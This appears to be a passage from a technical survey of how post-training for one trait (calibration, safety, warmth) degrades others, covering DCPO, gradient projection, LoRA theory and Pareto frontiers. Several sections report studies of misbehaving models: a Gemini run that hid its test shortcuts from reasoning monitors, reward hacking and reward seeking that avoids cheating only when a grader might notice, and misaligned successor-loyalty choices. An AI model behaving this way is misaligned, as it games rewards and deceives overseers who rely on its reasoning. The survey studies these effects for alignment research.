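The model trained only for correctness had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.37 on HotpotQA and got 37% of the questions wrong. The two figures would match in this way if the model claimed to be certain of every answer. RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error on that task while reducing accuracy by less than a percentage point. Prompting the correctness-trained model to analyse its uncertainty lowered its ECE only to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the new reward. However, the RLCR model was still poorly calibrated on unfamiliar tasks.

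### Training the answer and the confidence separately

Ma and colleagues argue that a combined reward for accuracy and calibration puts the two in conflict. RLCR gives the whole reply a single reward, so a correct solution followed by "10% sure" earns 0.19, while the same solution followed by "100% sure" earns 1. Good reasoning therefore gets less reinforcement when the stated confidence is low. A correct answer still never scores below a wrong one, so the combined reward can weaken the training signal for accuracy but can't reverse it.

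Ma and colleagues also prove that if a model is overconfident and its more confident answers are more often right, a training step that lowers its average confidence also lowers its accuracy, because it makes those answers less likely. The proof treats each answer's confidence as fixed, although a model that states its confidence in words can keep the answer and change the number. It also leaves out the other way to reduce overconfidence, getting more answers right. The result therefore doesn't contradict Damani and colleagues' proof, which concerns the best possible answer and confidence under their reward rather than the direction of a single training step.

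Their alternative, decoupled calibration policy optimization (DCPO), gives each part of the reply its own reward. The model writes its reasoning and answer, then a marker, then its confidence. Correctness affects only the tokens before the marker, and the accuracy of the stated confidence affects only those after it. The confidence reward is

confidence reward = −|stated confidence − target|

The target combines whether this answer was right with the share of eight sampled answers to the same question that were right. If six of the eight are right and the two parts have equal weight, the target is 0.875 for a correct answer and 0.375 for a wrong one. Including the group's accuracy helps because measuring the absolute error of stated confidence against single outcomes would reward exaggeration. For an answer that is right 70% of the time, claiming 100% gives an expected error of 0.30, while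 an honest 70% gives 0.42. The two rewards aren't completely separate, since both still change the same weights.

These are the averages for Qwen3-8B on the five mathematics tests:

| Training | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, confidence from token probabilities | 60.4% | 0.248 |
| GRPO, confidence stated in words | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 |

Ma and colleagues emphasise that RLCR was about 4 points less accurate than the first version of GRPO. But RLCR also had to output its confidence in words, and it was only 0.9 points less accurate than the GRPO model that did the same. It was less accurate than that model only on the two short AIME papers, and more accurate on the other three tests. The programming results support the team's case better, since RLCR was less accurate than GRPO on all three tests, by 1.3 to 5.3 points, while DCPO roughly matched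 GRPO.

When the team removed the separation from DCPO but kept its other features, accuracy fell from 60.8% to 57.3% and ECE doubled to 0.258. This is the best evidence that training the two parts separately helps, because fewer other things changed. DCPO achieved both accuracy and calibration, which also counts against any general claim that the two are incompatible. The remaining disagreement is over how much a combined reward reduces accuracy, which seems to depend on the model and the task. Damani and colleagues started from a pretrained model with much to learn, while Ma and colleagues started from one that had already been post-trained.

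Later work has improved both approaches. *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps a combined reward based on the Brier score but also uses the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) suggests that part of the difficulty is noise introduced when the model writes its confidence as text. Its method, CREDO, calculates the confidence directly, so that ordinary gradient descent can reduce the calibration error. The paper reports improvements in both accuracy and calibration in mathematics and programming.

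*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) identifies another difficulty, which arises before reinforcement learning begins. If a model states nearly the same confidence every time, on-policy training has few other values to reinforce. The paper adds a round of SFT that teaches a wider range of confidences, based on the model's own sampled answers, and this improved calibration across 16 benchmarks. However, such preparation can reduce accuracy. When Damani and colleagues added a short SFT stage before RLCR on mathematics, ECE on other subjects fell from 0.25 to 0.18, but accuracy on them fell from 50.9% to 43.8%.

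## Why training for one trait can damage another

At least four mechanisms could explain the losses described so far. Two traits may occur together in the text a model learned from, so strengthening one also strengthens the other. The reward may measure only a stand-in for what developers want. Updates for one task may interfere with weights that another task depends on. Training may also narrow the range of answers a model gives. Each explanation implies a different remedy, so a developer who misidentifies the cause may fail to fix the loss.

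### Traits that occur together in text

Suppose that in a model's pretraining text, 60% of warm replies agree with the person they answer, compared with 30% of neutral replies. A model that predicts this text well has to learn the association between warmth and agreement. If fine-tuning then raises the share of warm replies from 20% to 90% of the model's answers, and teaches it nothing else about agreement, the model will agree 57% of the time, up from 36%.

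This account assumes that the association exists in the pretraining text and that fine-tuning moves the model towards a kind of writer found there, with all of that writer's habits. If so, prompting for the trait should cause some of the same loss without changing the weights. System prompts for warmth did often lower accuracy, though less consistently than training. Models pretrained on different text should also behave differently after the same post-training.

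Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether pretraining text has this kind of influence. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens and varied only the text about AI. For one model, they filtered out most discussion of AI. For two others, they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved either well or badly. They then told each model that it was an AI assistant and had it choose between two actions. In one scenario, for example, it could make its successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to its own. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any post-training:

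| Pretraining text | Questions the added documents covered | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added documents about bad behaviour | 51% | 40% |
| Added documents about good behaviour | 9% | 6% |

The last row is good evidence that models learn expectations about how an AI behaves and then act on them, at least in two-option questions. The effect persisted after post-training. After both models received the same SFT and DPO, and with a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model.

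Another result fits less well. The model pretrained on extra documents about bad behaviour was worse than the ordinary model before post-training but better afterwards. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to remove. If so, an association in the pretraining text doesn't reliably predict how a finished model will behave.

In an informal research update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that most of the safety-related properties it studied in Gemini seemed to come from the early stages of training (pretraining and SFT) rather than from reinforcement learning. The team cautions that this may not hold for other models or future versions of Gemini.

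If associated traits cause a loss, the remedy is to train on examples that break the association, such as warm replies that correct the user. The explanation's main weakness is that it's easy to apply after the fact, because almost any two traits occur together somewhere on the internet. To test it properly, researchers would have to measure the association in the text before predicting the size of the loss. The explanation also can't account for why fine-tuning on ShareGPT conversations lowered accuracy even when nobody had made the conversations warmer.

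### Rewards that measure a stand-in

A reward may match the goal behind it on most ordinary answers but not on a few. Training searches for answers that score well, so it tends to find ones that score well without meeting the goal. This is often called reward hacking, which Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, defines as actions that earn a high reward but that the designers didn't intend. In a well-known example, a program playing a boat-racing game learned to spin in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race.

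A model can take shortcuts on some tasks, for instance by writing code that returns the answers a test expects without doing the calculation. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Gemini 4 training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

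The model could avoid this penalty either by not taking shortcuts or by not writing about them. Counting only the shortcuts it wrote about would therefore have overestimated the improvement. The training also made the model less open about its shortcuts, which matters because developers read a model's reasoning to find out what it is doing. Google cites the episode as an example of why it doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning.

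If a faulty reward damages another trait, changing the reward should change the damage, even if the model, data and algorithm stay the same. The persuasion experiments support this explanation, since penalizing misaligned strategies, such as fabricating evidence, made them less common.

The usual remedy is to add the missing quality to the reward. The Gemini run suggests that this remedy has a limit, because training on a signal can make it useless for monitoring. Developers may therefore need to keep some measurements out of training.

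But many losses occur in training that uses no reward. The refusal and warmth experiments, for example, mostly used supervised fine-tuning on example answers. If the explanation also counted those examples as a stand-in for good behaviour, it would fit any possible loss and so couldn't be used to predict which ones will occur. Even where there is a reward, a developer can't predict which trait will suffer just from knowing that the reward is imperfect.

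### Updates that interfere with one another

Interference can be worked out mathematically for a single training step. Let L_R be a model's loss on reasoning problems and L_S its loss on safety examples, with gradients g_R and g_S. A safety step changes the weights by −η g_S, where η is the step size. For a small step, the change in the reasoning loss is approximately its gradient times the change in the weights:

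change in L_R ≈ g_R · (−η g_S) = −η (g_R · g_S)

The dot stands for the inner product, which multiplies the matching entries of two lists and adds the results. The safety step also improves reasoning if the inner product is positive, and makes it worse if the inner product is negative.

A model with only two weights might have a reasoning-loss gradient of (1, 0) and a safety-loss gradient of (−0.5, 1). With a step size of 0.1, one gradient descent step on the safety loss lowers that loss by 0.1 × (0.25 + 1) = 0.125. The inner product of the two gradients is 1 × (−0.5) + 0 × 1 = −0.5, so the same step raises the reasoning loss by 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05.

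Gradient projection removes the part of the safety gradient that conflicts with reasoning:

new g_S = g_S − (g_S · g_R) / (g_R · g_R) × g_R = (−0.5, 1) + 0.5 × (1, 0) = (0, 1)

The inner product with the reasoning gradient is now zero, so to a first approximation the step no longer affects reasoning. The safety loss falls by 0.1 instead of 0.125, so in this example protecting reasoning reduces progress on safety by a fifth.

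Two methods from 2026 apply this idea slightly differently. Orthogonal gradient projection, from Sun, Zhang and colleagues, removes all overlap between the safety gradient and a few reference gradients calculated from small sets of general examples. *SAVeR²*, from Sun, Liu and colleagues, removes the overlap only when it is harmful. If the safety gradient in the example were (0.5, 1), a safety step would also help reasoning. Orthogonal projection would still reduce the gradient to (0, 1), while SAVeR² would leave it unchanged.

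### Testing gradient projection

If interference causes the losses, then protecting the gradient for one ability should preserve that ability more than others. Sun, Zhang and colleagues checked this while training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on safety preferences with DPO. They took one reference gradient from examples of helpful answers and another from examples about truthfulness:

| Version | SimpleQA (short factual questions) | HHH (helpful, honest and harmless choices) |
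|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 3.33 | 88.77 |
| DPO, no protection | 1.57 | 87.52 |
| DPO, helpfulness gradient protected | 1.94 | 88.74 |
| DPO, truthfulness gradient protected | 3.17 | 87.54 |
| DPO, both protected | 3.35 | 90.68 |

Each gradient mainly protected the matching test, as the explanation predicts. Gradients that were calculated once and never updated gave no protection on SimpleQA, where the score was 1.50. This makes sense, because the gradients change as the weights move. However, the SimpleQA scores are so low that they differ by fewer than two questions in a hundred.

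Projection helped more when SFT came before DPO. Without projection, this longer training lowered the model's score on IFEval, the test of precise instructions, from 64.3 to 51.9. With projection, the score fell only to 64.0. However, projection made the drop in MMLU larger, from 73.5 to 70.6 instead of 72.1. A developer therefore has to choose which abilities to protect, and others may still decline. Projection also makes training slower. In one comparison, SFT took 1 hour 49 minutes by itself, 2 hours 56 minutes with projection, and just over 4 hours with general data mixed in instead.

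In the results for SAVeR², projection raised a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's score on MATH-500 from 90.6 to 93.1. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, the model scored 39.8 before safety training and 32.5 after it. Projection raised that score only to 33.7, recovering about one of the seven points lost and leaving the rest to be explained.

Sun, Liu and colleagues prove that their method limits the total loss to second-order terms, which depend on how sharply the loss curves. These terms can still matter: if the reasoning loss in the two-weight example had a second derivative of 4 along the second weight, the projected step would raise that loss by ½ × 4 × 0.1² = 0.02. The first-order approximation is also least informative about abilities the model has fully mastered, because the gradient is zero at the lowest point of a loss, so the approximation predicts no change from any small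 step.

### When LoRA protects an ability

Xue and Mirzasoleiman's theory of LoRA treats the model as a single matrix that turns inputs into outputs. The matrix starts with the best possible weights for a base task, which represents reasoning, and is then fine-tuned on a second task, which represents safety. The two tasks use separate directions in the input, so one matrix could do both perfectly.

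Full fine-tuning nevertheless destroys the base ability. The fine-tuning inputs contain faint noise in the directions that the base task uses, and the correct outputs don't depend on this noise. If training continues long enough, the model sets its weights for those directions to zero. Its base-task loss then rises to at least C, the loss of a model that always outputs zero.

LoRA can change the matrix in only r directions. Under the theory's assumptions, it uses them first for the fine-tuning task, which offers the largest improvement, and only spare directions go towards erasing the base task. The number of spare directions is called the overshoot. Apart from a term that vanishes as the noise shrinks, the result is

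base-task loss ≤ C × overshoot / intrinsic dimension of the base task

The intrinsic dimension is roughly the number of directions that contribute substantially to an ability. Formally, it is the sum of a matrix's squared singular values divided by the largest squared value. The singular values measure the matrix's strength in each direction. With an overshoot of 4, an ability with an intrinsic dimension of 118.5 would lose at most about 3% of C. With a dimension of 15.5 the limit is 26%, and with 1.2 the formula gives no useful limit.

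LoRA can also have too few directions to learn the new task. If that task has an intrinsic dimension of 10 and r is 1, at least 90% of C remains as loss on it. The theory therefore predicts that LoRA works best for adding a simple behaviour to a model while preserving a complex ability.

Refusal training on reasoning models may fit this description. In a 14-billion-parameter model, full fine-tuning changed most layers by the equivalent of 40 to 100 directions, while LoRA achieved similar safety with only one. The theory's explanation of why LoRA failed on a small instruction-following model is less certain, because the paper assumes that following instructions is a simpler ability than reasoning and doesn't measure the intrinsic dimension of either.

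Besides projection and LoRA, possible remedies for interference include smaller weight updates and mixing in examples of the ability developers want to keep. The strongest evidence that interference isn't the whole explanation comes from prompts, because warm system prompts lowered accuracy in some models without changing any weights. Interference also can't explain a loss that disappears when a prompt includes a few worked examples, if interference means that training has destroyed the ability.

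### A narrower range of answers

Reinforcement learning can reduce variety even when every answer is good. Suppose a model gives three answers with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their rewards are 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8. With β at 0.1, the RLHF formula given earlier changes the probabilities to 0.78, 0.17 and 0.04. The third answer is now about a fifth as likely as before because its reward was slightly lower.

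This does little harm when the user wants one correct solution, but it matters more when the user wants several ideas or when a researcher uses the model to predict how a varied group of people will behave. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, studied the second use. They collected transcripts of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and about 26 million responses. In one experiment, people pressed a key to say whether strings such as "seaplane" and "bunkpunk" were English words.

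The team measured the probability each language model gave to what each participant did. It compared pretrained models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families with versions post-trained to follow instructions, reason or process images. The post-trained versions made worse predictions in almost every comparison. The average differences were small, at 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-following models, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for vision models.

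Narrowing a model's predictions can worsen its score without making its top choice less accurate. Suppose 70% of people choose option A and 30% choose option B. The usual score for a prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice, so lower is better. A model that predicts 70% and 30% has an average score of 0.61, while a narrower model that predicts 99% and 1% has an average score of 1.39. But A is still the top choice for both models, and it is right 70% of the time. If post-training had only narrowed the predictions, the models' top choices should have matched people's responses at least as often as before.

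Binz and colleagues rule out narrowing as the only cause. The largest declines were in reasoning and in psycholinguistics, the study of how people process language. The team suggests that pretrained models learn human biases and rules of thumb from text, and that reasoning training replaces them with correct answers. Telling the models a participant's age, nationality and other details barely helped, changing the results by at most 0.02 standard deviations.

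Training had changed the models' top choices as well as narrowing their output, so choosing tokens more randomly probably wouldn't restore their ability to predict people. If narrowing were the only problem, developers could reverse much of it that way, without retraining. They could also strengthen the drift penalty or reward variety.

Fine-tuning can also improve a model's predictions of human behaviour when they are the training target. Centaur, a model fine-tuned on part of the psychology data, predicted behaviour in new tasks 0.28 standard deviations better than before fine-tuning. This result doesn't show that one model can be both a good assistant and a good simulator of people.

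### Why traits spread during reinforcement learning

A trait can become more common during reinforcement learning even if it doesn't cause the higher reward. If p is the share of a model's answers that have the trait, the RLHF formula implies that, when differences in reward are small compared with β,

change in p ≈ p × (1 − p) × (average reward with the trait − average reward without it) / β

Suppose 20% of a model's answers flatter the user and earn an average reward of 0.6, while the rest earn 0.5. With β at 1, the share of flattering answers rises by 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.016, or 1.6 percentage points. The increase is the same whether raters prefer the flattery itself, which is a flaw in the reward, or prefer better writing that happens to occur with flattery in the model's own answers. A developer could distinguish these causes by having raters compare versions of the same answer with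 and without the flattery.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a mathematical framework for measuring such pressures, called Trait Selection Decomposition. It describes which features of training make a trait more or less common. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks. One such strategy is reward seeking, in which a model reasons about what would earn a high reward and acts on it.

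A model can seek reward without reward hacking. Meinke gives the example of a model that could cheat on a programming task but decides against it because a grader would probably notice. Varied training might therefore remove many separate faults while encouraging a strategy that could produce new ones whenever the model doesn't expect a grader to notice.

Using a simplified mathematical model, *Physics of RL* similarly predicts that reward seeking can come to dominate even if it starts out very rare, provided the training is varied enough. Another simplified model, from Geodesic, focuses on the language model's state before reinforcement learning. It describes a "rich-get-richer" pattern in which a behaviour that is already common gets more chances to earn rewards, so small differences at the start can grow.

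Tests on real models have given mixed results. Apollo Research and OpenAI taught different checkpoints of one model that its grader rewarded one behavior while its users or developers wanted another, and found that later checkpoints chose the rewarded behavior more often. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to repeat this with the published Olmo 3 checkpoints from before and after RLVR and found no such shift. The two models had different training, so the second result doesn't refute the first, but it shows that RLVR doesn't always produce reward seeking.

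### Whether larger models avoid the loss

The evidence so far doesn't show that making a model larger is enough to solve the problem, though the extra weights might leave more room for a new behaviour. When Sun, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on safety examples without projection, IFEval scores fell by 5.4 points for the 0.5-billion-parameter model, 3.3 points for the 3-billion-parameter model and 7.0 points for the 7-billion-parameter model.

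Sun, Liu and colleagues applied SAVeR² to DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. The model's score on a test of safe reasoning rose from 47.1 to 78.4, while its MMLU score fell from 86.6 to 85.3. The loss is small, but the team designed the method to avoid such losses, so the result is weak evidence of how ordinary safety training would affect a model of that size.

In Binz and colleagues' comparison, later generations of pretrained Qwen models predicted human behaviour more accurately, but the gap between the pretrained and instruction-following versions grew from 0.02 standard deviations in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Post-training methods also changed between generations, so the comparison doesn't show whether greater capability widened the gap.

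### Choosing better preference data

Kim and colleagues reduced the degradation by choosing preference pairs more carefully. Their method, BALIGN, gives each pair a risk score based on three features. The first is how strongly the starting model leans towards one answer. A strong lean towards the preferred answer leaves little to learn, and a strong lean the other way requires a large change to the weights. The second is the difference in length between the two answers. DPO adds up contributions from every token, so a large difference in length can outweigh a difference in quality. The third is how closely the wording resembles the kind of general material that developers want the model to remember.

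Training on pairs where the starting model had only weak leanings barely reduced general ability. Training on a fifth group of pairs, which had higher risk scores on this feature than the four groups described earlier, produced a gain of only 1.75 points and a loss of 3.48.

The third feature, how similar a pair's wording is to general material, is a poor guide to which training examples will interfere with general ability. The least similar group caused a loss of 0.95 points and the most similar a loss of 0.85, although the team's theory suggests that similar wording leads to conflicting updates and should therefore cause the most forgetting. Similarity mainly affected how much the model learned, with gains of 3.80 points for the least similar group and 1.67 for the most similar.

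The full method used 5% of the available pairs. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after training on preferences about harmlessness:

| Training data | Gain on preferences | Loss of general ability |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 8.67 | 5.42 |
| Random 5% | 7.00 | 1.08 |
| 5% chosen by BALIGN | 10.82 | 0.93 |

The selected pairs gave the best result on both measures. But a random 5% also avoided most of the loss, so much of the benefit came from training on less data. Careful selection mainly increased the gain. A developer who sees a large loss could therefore start by testing a smaller random sample, which takes almost no work to prepare.

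### Moving alignment into pretraining

Developers could also teach wanted behaviour before post-training begins. This might reduce interference, because the model would learn the behaviour alongside its general abilities. The models that had read about well-behaved AI systems still scored 2 to 4 percentage points lower on average across seven general tests:

| Documents about good behaviour | Average | MMLU | ARC-Easy (school science) | PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) |
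|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 49 | 53 | 85 | 66 |
| Added throughout pretraining | 45 | 51 | 74 | 55 |
| Added in roughly the last tenth | 47 | 47 | 83 | 58 |
| Added in a short extra stage at the end | 47 | 47 | 83 | 63 |

All these models had gone through the same post-training. Adding the documents throughout pretraining lowered scores on each of the last two tests by 11 points, far more than the average drop. Adding them later preserved more reasoning ability but lowered the MMLU score by 6 points. The models given the documents later also kept most of the benefit. The model trained on them only at the end chose misaligned actions 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the one trained on them throughout.

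Tice and colleagues call the degradation minimal and suggest that changing a carefully tuned mixture of pretraining data might explain it. Each run took about 20,000 GPU-hours, so they trained each version only once, and some of the difference could be due to chance. The results don't support the idea that moving alignment into pretraining eliminates the degradation, although a better data mixture might.

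### Which explanation fits which case

The table matches the explanations to the main cases. A tie means that at least two fit the evidence about equally well.

| Case | Best explanation | Tie? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training to convince a simulated juror increased fabrication | Stand-in reward | No | Changing the reward made misaligned strategies less common |
| Warmth training increased factual errors | Associated traits or interference | Yes | Warm prompts sometimes lowered accuracy without changing weights, but fine-tuning without added warmth also caused losses |
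| The April 2025 update made GPT-4o more sycophantic | Stand-in reward | No, but the evidence is weak | OpenAI blamed the ratings, but reported no matched control |
| Training on short refusals damaged reasoning | Interference or narrowing | Yes | LoRA prevented most of the loss in some models, but so did replacing one repeated thought with varied ones |
| RLVR made models overconfident | Stand-in reward or narrowing | Yes | The reward ignored confidence, and training also concentrated the token probabilities |
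| Rewarding correct answers reduced "I don't know" replies | Stand-in reward | No | Rewarding that reply on unanswerable problems made it much more common |
| A penalty on Gemini's reasoning hid shortcuts | Stand-in reward | No | The penalty applied to what the model wrote about shortcuts |
| RLHF lowered GPT-3's scores on public tests | Interference | No | Adding pretraining updates restored most of the scores |
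| Post-trained models predicted people less well | Narrowing or interference | Yes | Narrowing can't explain why the models' top choices also became less accurate |

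## How to map a trade-off as a Pareto frontier

Testing one model shows only one combination of two traits. To find out how much of one trait is lost for each gain in the other, a developer can make many versions of the model, test them all on both traits and discard any version that another beats on one trait and at least matches on the other. The remaining versions form a Pareto frontier for the versions tried, and a better training method could improve on it.

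### The procedure

1. Choose the traits and their scales. Higher should be better on every scale, so a harmful-answer rate of 30% becomes a safety score of 70.
2. Vary one training setting over its whole range, and keep the starting model and all other settings fixed. Include the starting model itself.
3. Test every version on every trait, with the same questions, prompts and scoring rules.
4. Discard the dominated versions.
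5. Report the uncertainty. Repeat some training runs with different random seeds. Then draw a new set of test questions at random from the old one, allowing repeats, and recompute the frontier. After a thousand such draws, the share in which a version stays on the frontier shows how secure its place is.

Picking the best of many versions by their test scores also exaggerates how good they are, because some scored well by luck. A developer can avoid this by using half of the questions to choose the versions and reporting their scores on the other half.

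The fourth step removes fewer versions as the number of traits grows, because being best at any one trait is enough to keep a version. In one experiment, *Pareto Merging* (2024) combined eight image models and scored the results on eight objectives. None of the 30 combined versions dominated another.

### Which setting to vary

| Setting | Cost of one more version | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Weights on different rewards | A new training run | Evenly spaced weights can give bunched results |
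| Strength of the drift penalty (β) | A new training run | The penalty restrains wanted and unwanted changes alike |
| Mixture of training data | A new training run | The amount of training on each trait may change too |
| Number of epochs (passes through the data) | Almost nothing, if the developer saves checkpoints | An early checkpoint may differ from a run planned to stop there |
| Averaging the weights of two models | Testing only | The averages may be worse than models trained for the same balance |

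The choice matters because different settings can produce different frontiers for the same traits. With InstructGPT, for example, mixing in pretraining updates recovered lost test scores with a much smaller drop in reward than strengthening the drift penalty. A developer who has time for only a few runs might therefore learn more from trying two settings than from exploring one in detail.

Saving checkpoints takes less compute than any other way of getting extra points. Huang and colleagues trained their safety models for five epochs, so saving a copy after each would have given five versions from a single run. But they also lowered the learning rate during training. A copy saved after two epochs would therefore not have had the small final updates of a run planned for two epochs, and might score worse as a result.

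The order of training stages is another setting that could be varied. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that agents trained for safety and then for helpfulness kept their safety gains, although earlier studies had usually found that later training eroded safety.

A map made with one model may not apply to another. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) compared ordinary LoRA with SafeLoRA, a variant designed to preserve safety, and chose among checkpoints with different ranks, layers and numbers of epochs. SafeLoRA made two Llama models safer but less accurate on all four fine-tuning datasets. It made Qwen-8B less safe and less accurate on a science dataset.

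### The safety tax models as a frontier

The four models from the safety tax experiment can serve as a worked example. Safety here is 100 minus the harmful-answer rate, and reasoning is average accuracy on the three tests.

| Model | Reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning model, no safety training | 63.40 | 39.6 |
| Reasoning model with reasoned refusals | 56.31 | 69.2 |
| Original chat model | 40.76 | 83.3 |
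| Reasoning model with short refusals | 32.49 | 99.2 |

Each row has a lower reasoning score and a higher safety score than the one above it, so no model dominates another and all four are on the frontier. The amount of reasoning lost per point of safety gained rises along the frontier. Moving from no safety training to reasoned refusals gains 29.6 points of safety and loses 7.1 points of reasoning. Moving from reasoned to short refusals gains another 30.0 points of safety but loses 23.8 points of reasoning, more than three times as much.

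The frontier is rough because the models differ in their stage of training and their data rather than in one setting. A proper map could vary only the number of reasoned refusals, from zero to 1,000, to show whether the first hundred already provide most of the safety gain.

The reasoning scores are also uncertain. A third of the average comes from AIME, which has only 30 questions, so one more correct answer on it raises the average by 1.1 points. Treating every answer as an independent trial gives a rough 95% interval for the 7.1-point drop with reasoned refusals, from a 2-point gain to a 16-point drop. If the true drop were zero, the model with reasoned refusals would dominate the one without safety training. The safety scores are more precise, with margins of about 3 points or less, because each is based on 1,000 prompts. None of these margins includes the variation between repeated training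 runs.

The other two reasoning models that Huang and colleagues tested have different frontiers, using GPQA as the only measure of reasoning. For the DeepSeek model, the version with short refusals matches the original chat model's GPQA score of 40.40 and is safer, so the chat model is not on the frontier. For LIMO-32B, the version with reasoned refusals is not on the frontier because it lost accuracy without becoming safer.

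### What a weighted sum chooses

A developer who has to release one model needs a way to choose from the frontier. A common method is a weighted sum:

score = w × reasoning + (1 − w) × safety

Here w is the weight on reasoning, between 0 and 1. These are the scores at three weights:

| Model | w = 0.5 | w = 0.7 | w = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 51.5 | 56.3 | 61.0 |
| Reasoned refusals | 62.8 | 60.2 | 57.6 |
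| Original chat model | 62.0 | 53.5 | 45.0 |
| Short refusals | 65.8 | 52.5 | 39.2 |

Short refusals have the highest weighted score when w is below about 0.56, reasoned refusals when w is between about 0.56 and 0.81, and the model without safety training when w is higher. Short refusals score 30.0 points higher on safety than reasoned refusals and 23.82 points lower on reasoning, so the first threshold is where 30.0 × (1 − w) = 23.82 × w, which gives w = 0.557.

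The original chat model never has the highest weighted score, whatever the weight. It comes closest at the weight where the two refusal-trained models tie, but is still 2.4 points behind them. On a graph with reasoning on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical axis, a straight line joins those two models. At the chat model's reasoning score of 40.76, the line is at a safety score of 88.8. The chat model's safety score is 83.3, which is 5.5 points below the line.

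Points with the same weighted score form a straight line, and a higher score moves that line outwards. The winning model is the last one the line touches. If the frontier has a dent, the line always passes the models inside it before reaching a model on one side of the dent. Changing w tilts the line but doesn't bend it, so no weight can select a model in a dent. *Representation in District-Based Elections* (2026), which uses the same mathematics for voting, calls such a point "unsupported", meaning that it is efficient but no linear weight makes it the best choice.

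The weights also depend on the scales. Suppose the developer rescales both traits so that the worst of the four models scores 0 and the best scores 100. Reasoned refusals then overtake short ones at a weight of about 0.40 instead of 0.56, so equal weights now favour the other model, although the models and test results are the same. This kind of rescaling doesn't change which models are dominated or which lie in a dent.

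Other rules can lead a developer to choose the original chat model. It is the only one of the four that scores at least 40 for reasoning and at least 80 for safety, so a developer who requires both would have to choose it. Another rule, Tchebycheff scalarization, measures how far each model falls short of the best score on each trait, here 63.40 and 99.2, and favors the model whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest. With equal weights, the chat model's largest shortfall is 22.6 points, compared with 30.0 for reasoned refusals and 30.9 for short ones. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) lists this rule as a way to combine rewards during training, along with weights that change as training proceeds.

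The dent could be due to chance in the test results. If the original chat model had answered nine AIME questions correctly instead of five, it would lie just above the line and would score best under some weights.

### Sending requests to two models at random

A developer can reach any point on the line between two models' scores without more training by randomly sending each request to one of the two models. Suppose a service uses the short-refusal model with probability 0.65 and the reasoned-refusal model with probability 0.35. Its average reasoning score is 0.65 × 32.49 + 0.35 × 56.31 = 40.8, and its average safety score is 88.7. The service dominates the original chat model on both averages. *Friend or Foe* (2025), a theoretical paper on delegating decisions to an AI whose goals are unknown, uses the same argument to remove options from a frontier.

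These averages describe the service as a whole, not any single answer. A student with a hard problem still gets either the better or the worse reasoner. Someone who sends the same harmful request five times has an 88% chance of reaching the less safe model at least once. For safety, a consistent model may be preferable even if its average is lower.

The same reasoning explains when weighted sums can find the whole frontier. A language model chooses its answers at random, so a single model could in principle imitate any mixture of two others. *SURF* (Jiang, Huang and Chen, 2026) gives conditions under which every point on the frontier is best for some weight. They hold for an idealised model that can assign any probabilities to its answers and is optimised perfectly with a drift penalty. Real models are more limited and their training is imperfect, so their frontiers can have dents.

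Dents in the frontier may matter little in practice. *Metanetworks as Regulatory Operators* (2025) compared weighted sums, which cannot reach points inside a dent, with a method that can, in a bias-reduction experiment on census data. The two frontiers looked similar, though the second method needed fewer settings to cover much of its frontier.

### Spacing the reward weights

A developer who trains with several reward weights might try 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Evenly spaced weights rarely give evenly spaced models. In the earlier antibiotics example, the starting model agrees with the mistaken parent 30% of the time. Suppose the reward is w for agreeing and 1 − w for correcting the mistake. The RLHF formula then gives these rates of agreement:

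| Weight on approval | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.5 | 5% | 14% | 30% | 54% | 76% |
| β = 0.1 | 0% | 0% | 30% | 98% | 100% |

With the weaker penalty, four of the five runs end up at the extremes, so the developer learns almost nothing about the middle of the frontier.

SURF corrects the spacing during training. It starts with evenly spaced weights, trains a version of the model with each weight for a while, and measures the distances between neighbouring results. It then estimates how fast the results move as the weight changes, chooses new weights that should divide the frontier into equal lengths, and continues training from the existing versions.

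Jiang and colleagues tested SURF on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, with one reward for the quality of summaries of Reddit posts and another for their factual accuracy. With evenly spaced weights, the largest gap between neighbouring versions was 5.9 times the smallest. With SURF and the same amount of training per version, the largest gap was 2.9 times the smallest, though this ratio varied widely between batches of test prompts.

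### Comparing frontiers by hypervolume

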